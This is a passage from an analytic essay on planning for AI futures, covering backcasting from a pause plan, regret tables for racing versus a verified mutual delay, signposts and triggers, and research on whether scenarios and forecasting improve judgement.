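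| Plan A's pause continues past 2040 because nobody has solved alignment | Success so far | Success | Success while the pause holds |

The middle row shows why catastrophe needs a careful definition. Carlsmith's broad definition would probably include a permanent dictatorship, but a definition that mentions only extinction would not.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* asks what people could do to improve the future if humanity survives. Whether this deserves more effort than survival depends on how likely survival already is. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and would then achieve 30 percent of its potential, for an expected value of 24 percent. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of survival raises the expected value to 27 percent, while adding ten to the quality of the future raises it to 32 percent. If the chance of survival is only 20 percent,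 the expected value starts at 6 percent, and it rises to 9 percent with the first change and 8 percent with the second. Raising the lower of the two figures adds more value, so someone as worried about extinction as MIRI has good reason to put survival first.

Plan A is closest to the viatopian view until about 2040. Keeping progress reversible leaves later generations more choices, and the ideas about dividing up the galaxies appear in an epilogue. But the plan would be a failure for someone who considers privacy essential, because its monitoring gives governments physical access to most of what people ask AI systems to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan caps AI services that are guaranteed not to keep users' data at the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cap for services without any such protection is 100 billion, a million times as many. The scenario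 team replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that governments could spy on people under most of the alternatives too.

An intermediate target makes backcasting easier, because the researcher has fewer steps to work out and people with different ideals can agree on it. It is also harder to test. An observer in 2035 could check whether voters can still change AI policy and whether any single group could seize power with AI, but "good futures remain reachable" could describe almost any world that hasn't yet ended badly. Keeping every option open also leaves bad outcomes possible, since a government that can reverse a mistake can usually reverse a good decision too.

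### When a hopeful path misleads

Readers can easily mistake a list of necessary conditions for a plan that would work. Plan A needs time for alignment research, but time doesn't guarantee a solution. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He has more hope if a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, can work on it for a few years. But making those AI researchers trustworthy would require people to solve a large part of the alignment problem first.

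A condition may also be less necessary than it seems. Alexander calls the joint regime with China the linchpin of Plan A, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing America would also slow China. Anyone working backwards should therefore try to reach each condition by at least two routes before calling it essential.

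A scenario written to reach a good outcome also tends to include convenient steps. Plan A openly assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they realistically would. This is reasonable in a recommendation addressed to Americans. It is less clear which of the later successes follow from the deal and which are hopes. For instance, voters approve a generous dividend partly because trustworthy AI advisers persuade them that it will work. A reader of the announcement noticed that the government never takes over the AI companies, although it would have the legal means and strong political reasons to do so. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a more basic doubt, that millions of AI systems as good as top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. The scenario tries to prevent this by making its publicly released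 AI systems bad at AI research.

Some steps also need cooperation from people who would lose by cooperating. The authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, since those companies would have to publish their methods and let competitors catch up. The scenario assumes a government determined enough to overcome this opposition. A real government would need either something to offer the companies or the power to overrule them, so the list should include one of these as a condition, with its own steps.

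Researchers can look for such gaps by working backwards from a bad future instead. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) starts from a future in which AI has gone badly and examines what led there. A researcher could apply this method to Plan A by assuming that the deal has collapsed in 2034 and listing the five most likely causes. If no step in the plan addresses one of these causes, the plan is missing a condition. It also helps to note beside each step who has to act, what they would gain, and whether the author expects them to act or only hopes they will.

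### The six-month delay, worked backwards

Suppose the signatories want the delay to run from July to December 2027. The target is still that, by the end, testers catch nine in ten planted faults and no outsider has overtaken the signatories.

1. **During the delay.** Safety researchers need computers and access to the strongest models, and no signatory can be training in secret. The companies must also have agreed how to restart. Otherwise each will spend December preparing to be first.
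2. **By July 2027.** For secret training to be difficult, every signatory must have declared its chips, and inspectors must be able to tell whether a chip is serving customers or training a new model. Testers also need a score from before the delay to compare with the final one.
3. **By early 2027.** Inspectors need the equipment to do this. If it takes one to two years to develop and work begins in January 2027, it will be ready between January 2028 and January 2029, after the delay has ended.

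The dates therefore don't work, and someone planning forwards from the announcement of a delay might not have noticed until the summer. Some of the development has already begun, so the gap may be smaller, but a prudent planner wouldn't count on it. The signatories could wait until 2028 or 2029, as Plan A does for its six-month stop, or they could accept cruder checks. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that declarations and physical inspections would be enough to enforce a ban on AI research that uses a lot of computing power, without giving inspectors digital access to the data centres. This would protect the companies' secrets, but chips that are still serving customers would be harder to check.

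A company could now ask the auditor it must hire under the White House accord to count its chips as well, and could help pay for the monitoring devices. Neither step addresses developers outside the agreement. If only American developers sign, their lead over Chinese ones will barely outlast the delay. Better protection against theft could help preserve that lead, but if the signatories want a comfortable margin by July 2027, they will probably have to persuade the Chinese developers to join.

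## Comparing plans across many futures

The signatories of a six-month delay can't be sure that Chinese developers will join, or that alignment will be hard enough to need the extra time. Working backwards from one good future gives them little idea of how the delay would turn out in others. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for this kind of problem. Analysts begin with one or more plans, estimate how each would do in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plans and repeat.

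### A water plan in 200 futures

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, drew up a long-range plan that left out climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency test the plan.

1. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.
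2. Analysts ran the plan through 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and so on. It failed in about 120 of them.
3. They looked for a simple description of those failures. High costs came mainly from three things happening together: rain and snow decreased by a tenth or more, less of the water soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imports more than expected.
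4. They revised the plan. If the agency took the same first steps but checked every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand, and acted when it found one, the plan failed in only about 30 futures. More recycling and water storage cut this to 25, and the agency chose that version.

Most of the improvement came from agreeing to check and respond. The original plan failed in 60 percent of the 200 futures, but that doesn't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing, because nobody knew how likely each future was.

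The method can also expose a conclusion that depends on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that protected insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners nothing after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 quantities, including that payment, and found the guarantee saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. Congress renewed it. RAND chose both examples to illustrate its own method, so they don't show how often the method helps.

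### Few uses in AI so far

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, applied robust decision making to thousands of possible futures for an economy with rapidly advancing AI. The aim was to find policies that keep the economy growing while limiting inequality, which is a different problem from deciding whether rival developers should pause. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, calls this kind of computer modelling a blind spot in AI governance. It suggests an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of futures, but warns that think tanks using the same model might all make the same mistakes.

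Other groups compare actions across a few futures through discussion. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI laboratories, unions and other organisations considered two very different futures. They looked for actions worth taking that year in either case.

A water agency can base its model on rainfall records, but nobody has comparable data on how much safer AI would become with six more months of work. A model of the delay would therefore have to include several competing assumptions about it, and if all of them are wrong, running the model ten thousand times won't correct the error.

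### Racing, delaying alone or delaying together

The basic steps can also be done by hand. Suppose a leading developer can race, delay alone or join a verified mutual delay. Alignment may be easy or hard, and the developer's main rival may be cautious or reckless. The table shows an invented score out of 100 for each plan in each future. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, which is how far it scores below the best plan for that future.

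| Plan | Easy alignment, cautious rival | Easy alignment, reckless rival | Hard alignment, cautious rival | Hard alignment, reckless rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90 (0) | 80 (0) | 20 (60) | 10 (50) | 60 |
| Delaying alone | 80 (10) | 40 (40) | 70 (10) | 20 (40) | 40 |
| Verified mutual delay | 80 (10) | 60 (20) | 80 (0) | 60 (0) | 20 |

For example, racing scores 20 when alignment is hard and the rival is cautious. A mutual delay scores 80 in that future, so racing has a regret of 60.

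Racing does badly whenever alignment is hard, and delaying alone has its largest regrets when the rival is reckless. A mutual delay is never much worse than the best choice, so a developer that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose it.

The developer could instead compare averages. If the rival is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, racing scores 85 on average when alignment is easy and 15 when it is hard. A mutual delay scores 70 either way. Racing therefore has the higher average only if the chance of hard alignment is below 15/70, or about 21 percent. This threshold is 14 percent if the rival is certainly cautious and 29 percent if it is certainly reckless, so with these scores only a large change in the developer's view of the rival would move it much.

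However, the table assumes that the developer can get a mutual delay by choosing it. If a reckless rival would sign and then cheat undetected, the developer would in effect be delaying alone, and its scores in the two reckless futures would drop to 40 and 20. Racing would then have the higher average whenever the chance of hard alignment was below 42 percent. The largest regret from trying for a mutual delay would rise to 40, still less than the 60 from racing.

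In the table, the delay has regrets only when alignment is easy. Signatories could reduce them by agreeing to end the delay early if tests show that their AI is safe. If this recovered half of what they lose in the easy futures, the largest regret would fall to 10 and the balance point to 12 percent. But the tests could wrongly pass unsafe AI. If they did so one time in ten when alignment was hard, and the result was then as bad as racing, the option to end early would gain 7.5 points on average if alignment was easy and lose 5.5 if it was hard. It would be worth including unless the chance of hard alignment was above about 58 percent.

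### Writing out what happens next

A mutual delay can score 80 even if no one has explained how to get the rival to agree to it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes a test that requires such an explanation. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether any actor could do better by acting differently. They can then ask what would happen if, for example, alignment was much harder than expected or a company's CEO secretly wanted to be a dictator.

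The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plan while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a pause before either has a superhuman coder. The writers realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it and changed which policies they considered most urgent. The table above couldn't have revealed this problem because it has no dates.

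Writing a story can also show that a policy doesn't address the main danger. Suppose a law makes AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and its Chinese competitor is two months behind. The law might have prevented some earlier risky releases, but it would do little to help OpenBrain decide whether to shut Agent-4 down and give up its lead.

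Supporters of liability can reply that they worry more about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still exist to punish careless companies. The AI Futures Project accepts this and agrees that a policy can be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. It suggests that supporters of such a policy write a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to contrive it.

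Writing out what happens after a plan succeeds shows that some proposals are incomplete. "Beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what the United States should do the following year, if China sees that it has lost and starts a national effort to catch up. The United States might sabotage the Chinese project, offer to share the technology or do nothing. Racing scores 90 in one of the table's futures, even though nobody has specified what the winner does next.

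A reader of the post objected that the equilibrium question is a poor guide to presidents who act out of pride or on a whim. Someone replied in the AI Futures Project's comments that a plan can depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as the planner gives a reason to expect it. This seems right, since the aim is to make people explain surprising behaviour instead of assuming it.

Passing the test isn't enough to recommend a policy, because a good writer can produce a success story for many bad policies. The AI Futures Project also wants policies to work in many other plausible futures. It considers even one-page scenarios useful, so a developer could write one for each column of the table.

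### What a government would need in a crisis

From 2008 to 2020, the British government ranked an influenza pandemic at the top of its register of risks, but it didn't plan for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that governments should focus less on predicting the next crisis and more on what they could do in many different ones.

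Their paper, from August 2026, covers four threats: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks or accidents, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each threat, the scenarios vary in three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has improved itself. That makes eight combinations per threat, or 32 in total, though the paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

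A capability combines something a government can do with something it can do it to, such as cutting off the deployment of a model. The researchers listed 65 capabilities and judged them by asking:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?
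- How much would it help, on a scale of 1 to 3?
- How much harm would using it do, on a scale of 1 to 3?

The raters had time to assess only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated up to 12 of the 13 as both helpful and necessary, so a government with most of them might still be unable to respond. If each of 12 necessary capabilities had an independent 90 percent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 percent of the time. One scenario, about winning a race to AGI, had no necessary capabilities, which could mean that the list is incomplete or that an emergency response is the wrong remedy.

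Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the capabilities under several rules that a government might follow. One rule counts the scenarios where a capability helps without doing severe harm, while another counts only those where it is also irreplaceable. Putting government institutions on a crisis footing and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. If this result holds up, governments could start with these two capabilities before agreeing on which risks are most likely or how cautious to be.

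The rules agree partly because most of them count a capability whenever it helps at least moderately. The one rule that requires a decisive effect gives a different result. Mobilising institutions is decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model comes top with 32 percent. Changing the rule also leaves the scenario probabilities unchanged. The researchers gave every scenario the same weight, and they acknowledge that this makes the choice of scenarios an implicit weighting. In an older American exercise, for example, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorists would have scored 80 percent.

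The paper recommends deciding in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, which costs little enough to justify on weak evidence. More expensive capabilities need a fuller study, and the paper doesn't specify when to pay for them.

### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that shows which future is becoming more likely. It becomes a trigger when someone ties a response to it. In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues use multiweek software projects as one signpost and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research as another.

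AI may already have passed the software signpost, depending on the kind of software. In METR's latest tests, the best models had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person about a working week, which is too short to meet the signpost. But Redwood Research estimates that models can handle much longer software tasks when the work is cheap and easy to check, and the best models can probably already do several weeks' work of that kind. Developers who need the projects to succeed almost every time could reasonably say that AI hasn't passed the signpost.

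It is even harder to tell whether AI has automated half of AI research. OpenAI's figures for research tasks completed without help don't show this, because they are success rates on particular tasks, which make up an unknown share of the company's research. A useful signpost would specify the tasks, the success rate and who does the measuring. For example, signatories could agree to meet when METR finds that a model completes half of its 80-hour software tasks.

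Even a precise trigger is useless if it comes too late. Suppose governments want devices for monitoring chips in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. If the devices take a year to develop, work has to start when AI can complete 250-hour tasks. If they take two years, it has to start at about 31 hours, which the best models have already passed. Waiting until AI can complete 80-hour projects would leave about 19 months, too little for two years of development.

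A government that checked its signposts once a year could also notice one almost a year late, and at this rate the horizon would have grown nearly eightfold by then. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time. Secrecy makes the delay worse. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out that where everyone keeps information classified, outsiders may not see a signpost until they already need to act.

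Planners can work out how long each response takes and set its trigger early enough to allow for it. Some preparations have to begin before any trigger is reached. Sarma and colleagues, for example, would tie help for displaced workers to actual job losses, but governments need years to prepare the laws, money and retraining programmes for it.

### How automatic should a response be?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a good threshold in advance, argue about what it means once AI reaches it, and can't foresee which response will suit the circumstances.

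In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues for firmer commitments, with AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies filing plans with a public registry that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to invest enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even though they wanted it to succeed.

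The two proposals seem compatible if responses are less automatic when a mistake would do more harm. When a model passes the 80-hour mark, signatories could automatically hold a meeting and admit inspectors, because a false alarm would do them little harm. Stopping all training by mistake would do far more, and Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. A group of named officials could have a fixed number of days to decide whether to stop training, so that a dispute over the measurement didn't become an excuse to do nothing.

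### Should probabilities decide?

Critics of robust planning would estimate the probabilities, however roughly, and choose the plan with the highest expected value. With the table's values, someone who gives hard alignment a 5 percent chance expects 81.5 points from racing and 70 from a mutual delay. If they chose the delay to limit their largest regret, they would give up 11.5 points on average to protect against something they consider unlikely.

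Ignoring probabilities also gives a lot of influence to whoever lists the futures. Suppose someone adds a future in which a mutual delay helps a dictator seize power, so that the delay scores 0 and racing scores 90. The delay's largest regret rises from 20 to 90, which makes racing the safer choice by this standard, even if the new future has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. At those odds, adding it would change the comparison of expected values by only about a tenth of a point. In the discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis Under Deep Uncertainty*, a defender of the approach accepts that the choice of futures can be arbitrary and rejects wildly unrealistic worst cases, but thinks analysts have reasonable ways to select relevant ones.

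Robust satisficing is an alternative to regret for judging robustness. It roughly means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine this rule and ask what makes it plausible. If "well enough" means at least 60 points, a mutual delay passes in all four futures and each of the other two plans passes in two. If it means at least 65, each plan passes in two. The result can depend on a pass mark that nobody has a strong reason to choose. Counting futures also seems most reasonable when they are about equally likely, and deciding that they are is itself a judgement about probability.

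Defenders of robust planning reply that people who must agree on a plan often can't agree on the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues warn that decisions based on predictions can end in gridlock when people argue about the forecasts, or in overconfidence when one forecast is accepted. A robust plan can appeal to people who expect different futures. For instance, the water agency's revised plan won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

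Expected value can justify preparing for futures other than the likeliest one. Mengesha grants that preventing an existential catastrophe has the highest expected value, but argues that some additional effort would achieve more if it went into coping with failures.

The two approaches often recommend the same plan. Suppose someone finds it equally plausible that the chance of alignment being hard is 5 percent or 95 percent. They should use the average, 50 percent, which gives a mutual delay 70 points and racing 50. They would choose the delay, as would someone trying to limit regret. The approaches conflict for people who are fairly confident that alignment is easy.

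If the rival is as likely as not to be reckless, someone who puts the chance that alignment is hard below 21 percent should race even if the agreement would hold. Someone who puts it above 42 percent should try for a mutual delay even if a reckless rival would cheat. Between those figures, the choice depends on whether the signatories can detect cheating, so research on verification could change the decision where more debate about alignment might not.

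## Evidence on whether these methods improve judgement

To choose well between racing and a mutual delay, a developer needs a good estimate of how likely alignment is to be hard. Researchers have tested whether scenarios and forecasting methods help people estimate probabilities more accurately, but mostly on subjects such as elections, wars and health rather than AI.

A method could make people's probabilities more accurate, reduce how often they are surprised, or lead them to better decisions. Researchers have measured accuracy many times, because they can compare a forecast with what happened. They have measured surprise much less, and the quality of decisions hardly at all, since nobody can see how an organisation would have fared if it had chosen differently.

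A method can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) make this point about superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The tournaments used questions that resolved quickly, and the goal was to make many correct predictions with few false alarms. Critics led by Nassim Taleb care more about warnings of disasters that could bring down a whole system, even if most of the warnings are false. If missing a disaster does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, catching one more disaster is worth up to 100 extra false alarms, although the forecaster's accuracy would look terrible.

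### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and their average was 0.47 percent. The two figures can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. This mistake is called the conjunction effect.

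Students made the same mistake. They put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, but the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. Suppose an invasion has a 1 percent chance, and a suspension would follow it 40 percent of the time. The chance of both is 0.4 percent, but someone who starts from the 40 percent may not lower their estimate enough.

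The experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The first group may have guessed too low because few of them thought of Poland. If so, the story reminded the second group of a real danger, which is what scenario writers hope for. But anyone who learns from the story should also raise their estimate for a suspension from any cause.

With long chains of premises, people usually err by estimating each step separately and getting an overall probability that is too low. Stories can cause the opposite error by making a plan with many steps look too safe. Success is easy to picture because it happens in one way, while the plan can fail at any step.

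Tversky and Kahneman also looked for remedies. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the basic version, 65 percent of students gave a higher answer to the second question. The table shows how often students made this mistake when the wording changed.

| | Answers as percentages | Answers as numbers out of 100 men |
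|---|---|---|
| Students weren't asked how many men were over 55 | 65% | 25% |
| Students estimated this too | 31% | 11% |

Someone presenting a scenario could use both remedies by asking readers to imagine 100 futures that start from today, then estimate in how many spies steal a leading AI model, in how many a race follows, with or without a theft, and in how many both happen. However, arguments and bets corrected the error much less when people were judging someone's personality, so these remedies may not work as well for stories about what an AI system or a president wants.

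### When more scenarios make forecasts worse

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project in which experts forecast political and economic events for almost 20 years. According to Collins's summary in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts did barely better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who combined many ideas, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything.

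Scenario consultants promise to reduce overconfidence. In a passage that Econlib (2006) quotes, Tetlock says they ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures and the forces that could lead to each. He tested this on some of his experts. One question, asked at about the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, was whether Canada would break up. When the experts considered only the basic outcomes, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. After they considered more detailed futures, which combined election results, the referendum, the economy and the level of ill feeling, the total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes.

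Imagining a detailed future makes people think of reasons it could happen, so they give each one a substantial chance without lowering the chances of the others enough. The foxes' judgement probably suffered most because they could see some merit in almost any story.

The usual remedy is to make people adjust their figures until they add up to 100 percent, but this doesn't necessarily restore the original judgement. Suppose a fox first gives Canada a 20 percent chance of breaking up. She then gives 25 percent to each of three ways it could break up and 35 percent to each of three ways it could hold together, for a total of 180 percent. Scaling everything down to 100 percent puts the chance of a break-up at 42 percent, more than twice her first answer. In Tetlock's experiment, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs', and the exercise didn't make the hedgehogs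 more open-minded either.

This is evidence against putting probabilities on a large set of vivid futures, which many scenario planners already avoid. A safer procedure would be to have people write down their estimate of the chance of a successful mutual delay before they read any scenarios, and then explain any large change in that estimate.

Scenarios did better as part of a short training course. Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a tournament described in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The team trained some forecasters to reason about probabilities and others to develop scenarios. The training took less than an hour a year. The scenario course taught people to consider more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change and assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Collins writes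 in *Better forecasting* that both kinds of training improved accuracy by around 10 percent.

That improvement is worthwhile for an hour of training, but it is small. If forecasters are scored by the square of their error, giving a 70 percent chance to an event that happened earns a score of 0.09. Cutting that score by a tenth is equivalent to having said about 71.5 percent. Tetlock himself, in a class published by Edge (2015), doubted that such training was the main long-term influence on performance and put more weight on practice. People get little practice at forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, because they never find out whether they were right.

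### What organisations gain

Companies and governments have used scenario planning for decades, but most writing about it explains how to do it. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that this literature claims the method is effective but rarely shows how a particular step leads to a particular result. Nielsen, in *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, describes the research as highly relevant to managers but not very rigorous, with many accounts from practitioners who are often biased. Roth et al. (2024), in *N factorial scenarios*, cite several studies that link scenario planning to more resilient organisations, but also reviews that describe this evidence as scarce. The European Environment Agency collected 52 studies that evaluate scenarios but found too little research on how scenarios influence decisions.

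*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to scenario planning. It describes the method's advantages as proven, although it also calls the method hard to define and measure. Among other benefits, it reports that scenario planning broadens participants' view of what matters and increases trust between them. Researchers often measure such changes with questionnaires, and the answers may be biased because participants know what the workshop was meant to achieve and may want to think their time was well spent. Even if their view does broaden, they may not make better decisions.

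Some studies look at what organisations do after using these methods. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of public reports from 24 large Australian companies that had used climate scenarios. Most companies gave few details of how they built the scenarios or how the results affected their strategy, and only some reported real changes in investment or risk management. Their assumptions also differed so much that investors could hardly compare the companies, which made it easy for a company to choose scenarios that made it look good. Many AI developers might also treat scenarios as paperwork if a law required them to publish some.

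A case from NASA shows how hard it can be to tell whether a scenario exercise has succeeded. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre was an "integrator" connecting NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote more familiar ones. The centre nevertheless later formed partnerships with industry and appointed a chief technologist.

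González and Heracleous, who studied the case, conclude that the exercise gradually changed people's thinking. This is plausible, but one of them had worked at NASA for more than three decades. Commercial spaceflight was also growing over the same years, so the centre might have found partners without the scenarios.

Comparing the profits of companies that do and don't plan with scenarios has a similar problem, because well-run companies may be more likely to try the method. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2022) argues for experiments instead. Researchers could randomly assign officials to a scenario workshop or an ordinary discussion of the same length, present everyone with the same unexpected crisis a month later, and have judges rate the responses without knowing who attended the workshop.

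### How AI forecasts have turned out

The 95 old predictions mentioned in Sarma and colleagues' RAND report came from a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who couldn't tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts. Most such predictions were informal and had vague targets that nobody tracked. The study is a good reason to distrust confident dates from that period, but it is weaker evidence about forecasters who now define the event and state a probability.

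In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran a tournament in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. Superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments for months and earned rewards for persuasive ones, but their forecasts hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3 percent.

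Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on a newer panel was probably still underestimating progress.

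Sarma and colleagues leave open whether to trust people who know about AI or people who know about forecasting. The AI specialists gave the gold medal nearly four times as high a probability as the superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more about the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to trust them more about extinction, because a superforecaster could accept that AI is progressing quickly and still expect people to notice the danger and stop it.

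Surveys of AI researchers are also unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The tests used to track progress also soon stop being useful. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on one test of expert knowledge in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, after which the best models' scores were too close to tell them apart. Models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on this test 57 percent of the time.

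Sarma and colleagues rate computing power, investment and the general movement towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific dates and economic forecasts as weak ones. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are. They don't measure how well each signal has predicted outcomes, because few forecasts have resolved and few outsiders have checked the models.

The report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, so readers should probably check the original study before relying on any one figure.

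### Why one good year proves little

The grades for AI 2027's predictions about 2025 can't show who is right among forecasters who expected the same things in 2025 but different things later. For example, suppose one forecaster expects AI to keep improving until 2035 and another expects it to stall in 2029. If they make the same predictions for 2027, nothing that happens that year can show who is right.

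A result helps show which of two forecasters has the better model only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose one gave an event a 60 percent chance, the other gave it 50 percent, and it happened. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give the first a 55 percent chance of having the better model. Ten independent results like this would raise that to 86 percent. But ten AI tests in the same year mostly measure the same progress, so they provide far fewer than ten independent results.

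There is a little evidence about longer forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analysed expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. Short-range results may therefore help identify which long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

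Yet even results from 25 years of data can depend on a single event. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. A record of forecasts about transformative AI would be even more fragile, because the main event can happen only once.

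### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasters are usually scored as if their forecasts had no effect on events. That assumption holds for the weather but not for a mutual agreement to delay, because the signatories read the forecasts and react to them. This effect is called reflexivity.

Suppose signatories to an agreement tighten inspections when they read a worrying forecast, so that the true chance of cheating is 60 percent minus half the published figure. If a forecaster publishes 40 percent, the true chance is also 40 percent, and her forecast is accurate. If she publishes 60 percent, the true chance falls to 30 percent, and her expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.30. She therefore scores better by publishing 40 percent than 60 percent, even though the exaggerated forecast would do more to prevent cheating.

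Publishing a forecast can also make it true. If everyone reads that there is a 10 percent chance of cheating, they may relax and comply, and the true chance may then be 10 percent. If they read 80 percent, they may prepare to cheat, and the true chance may be 80 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so we couldn't choose which to publish on accuracy alone.

Sarma and colleagues point out that reflexivity, the effect of forecasts on the events they predict, can be useful. The chip industry built its technology roadmaps around Moore's Law, which helped companies and governments plan together, and shared expectations about AI could similarly help coordinate safety research. But AI forecasters and AI companies also share friends and incentives, so optimistic or pessimistic stories can reinforce themselves and many forecasters can be wrong together.

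Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem. A forecaster could estimate the chance of cheating if inspectors visit every site, and be scored only if they do. She then isn't penalised for a warning that brought in the inspectors. However, signatories are most likely to inspect every site when they already suspect someone, so cheating may be more common in those cases than it would be if inspections were routine.

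### Is a poor track record conclusive?

When Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, he argued against giving much weight to the track record of a whole style of thinking, because such records are usually inconclusive. He also thought many valuable ideas came from people who worked on a neglected question and tried to be reasonable, without an established method.

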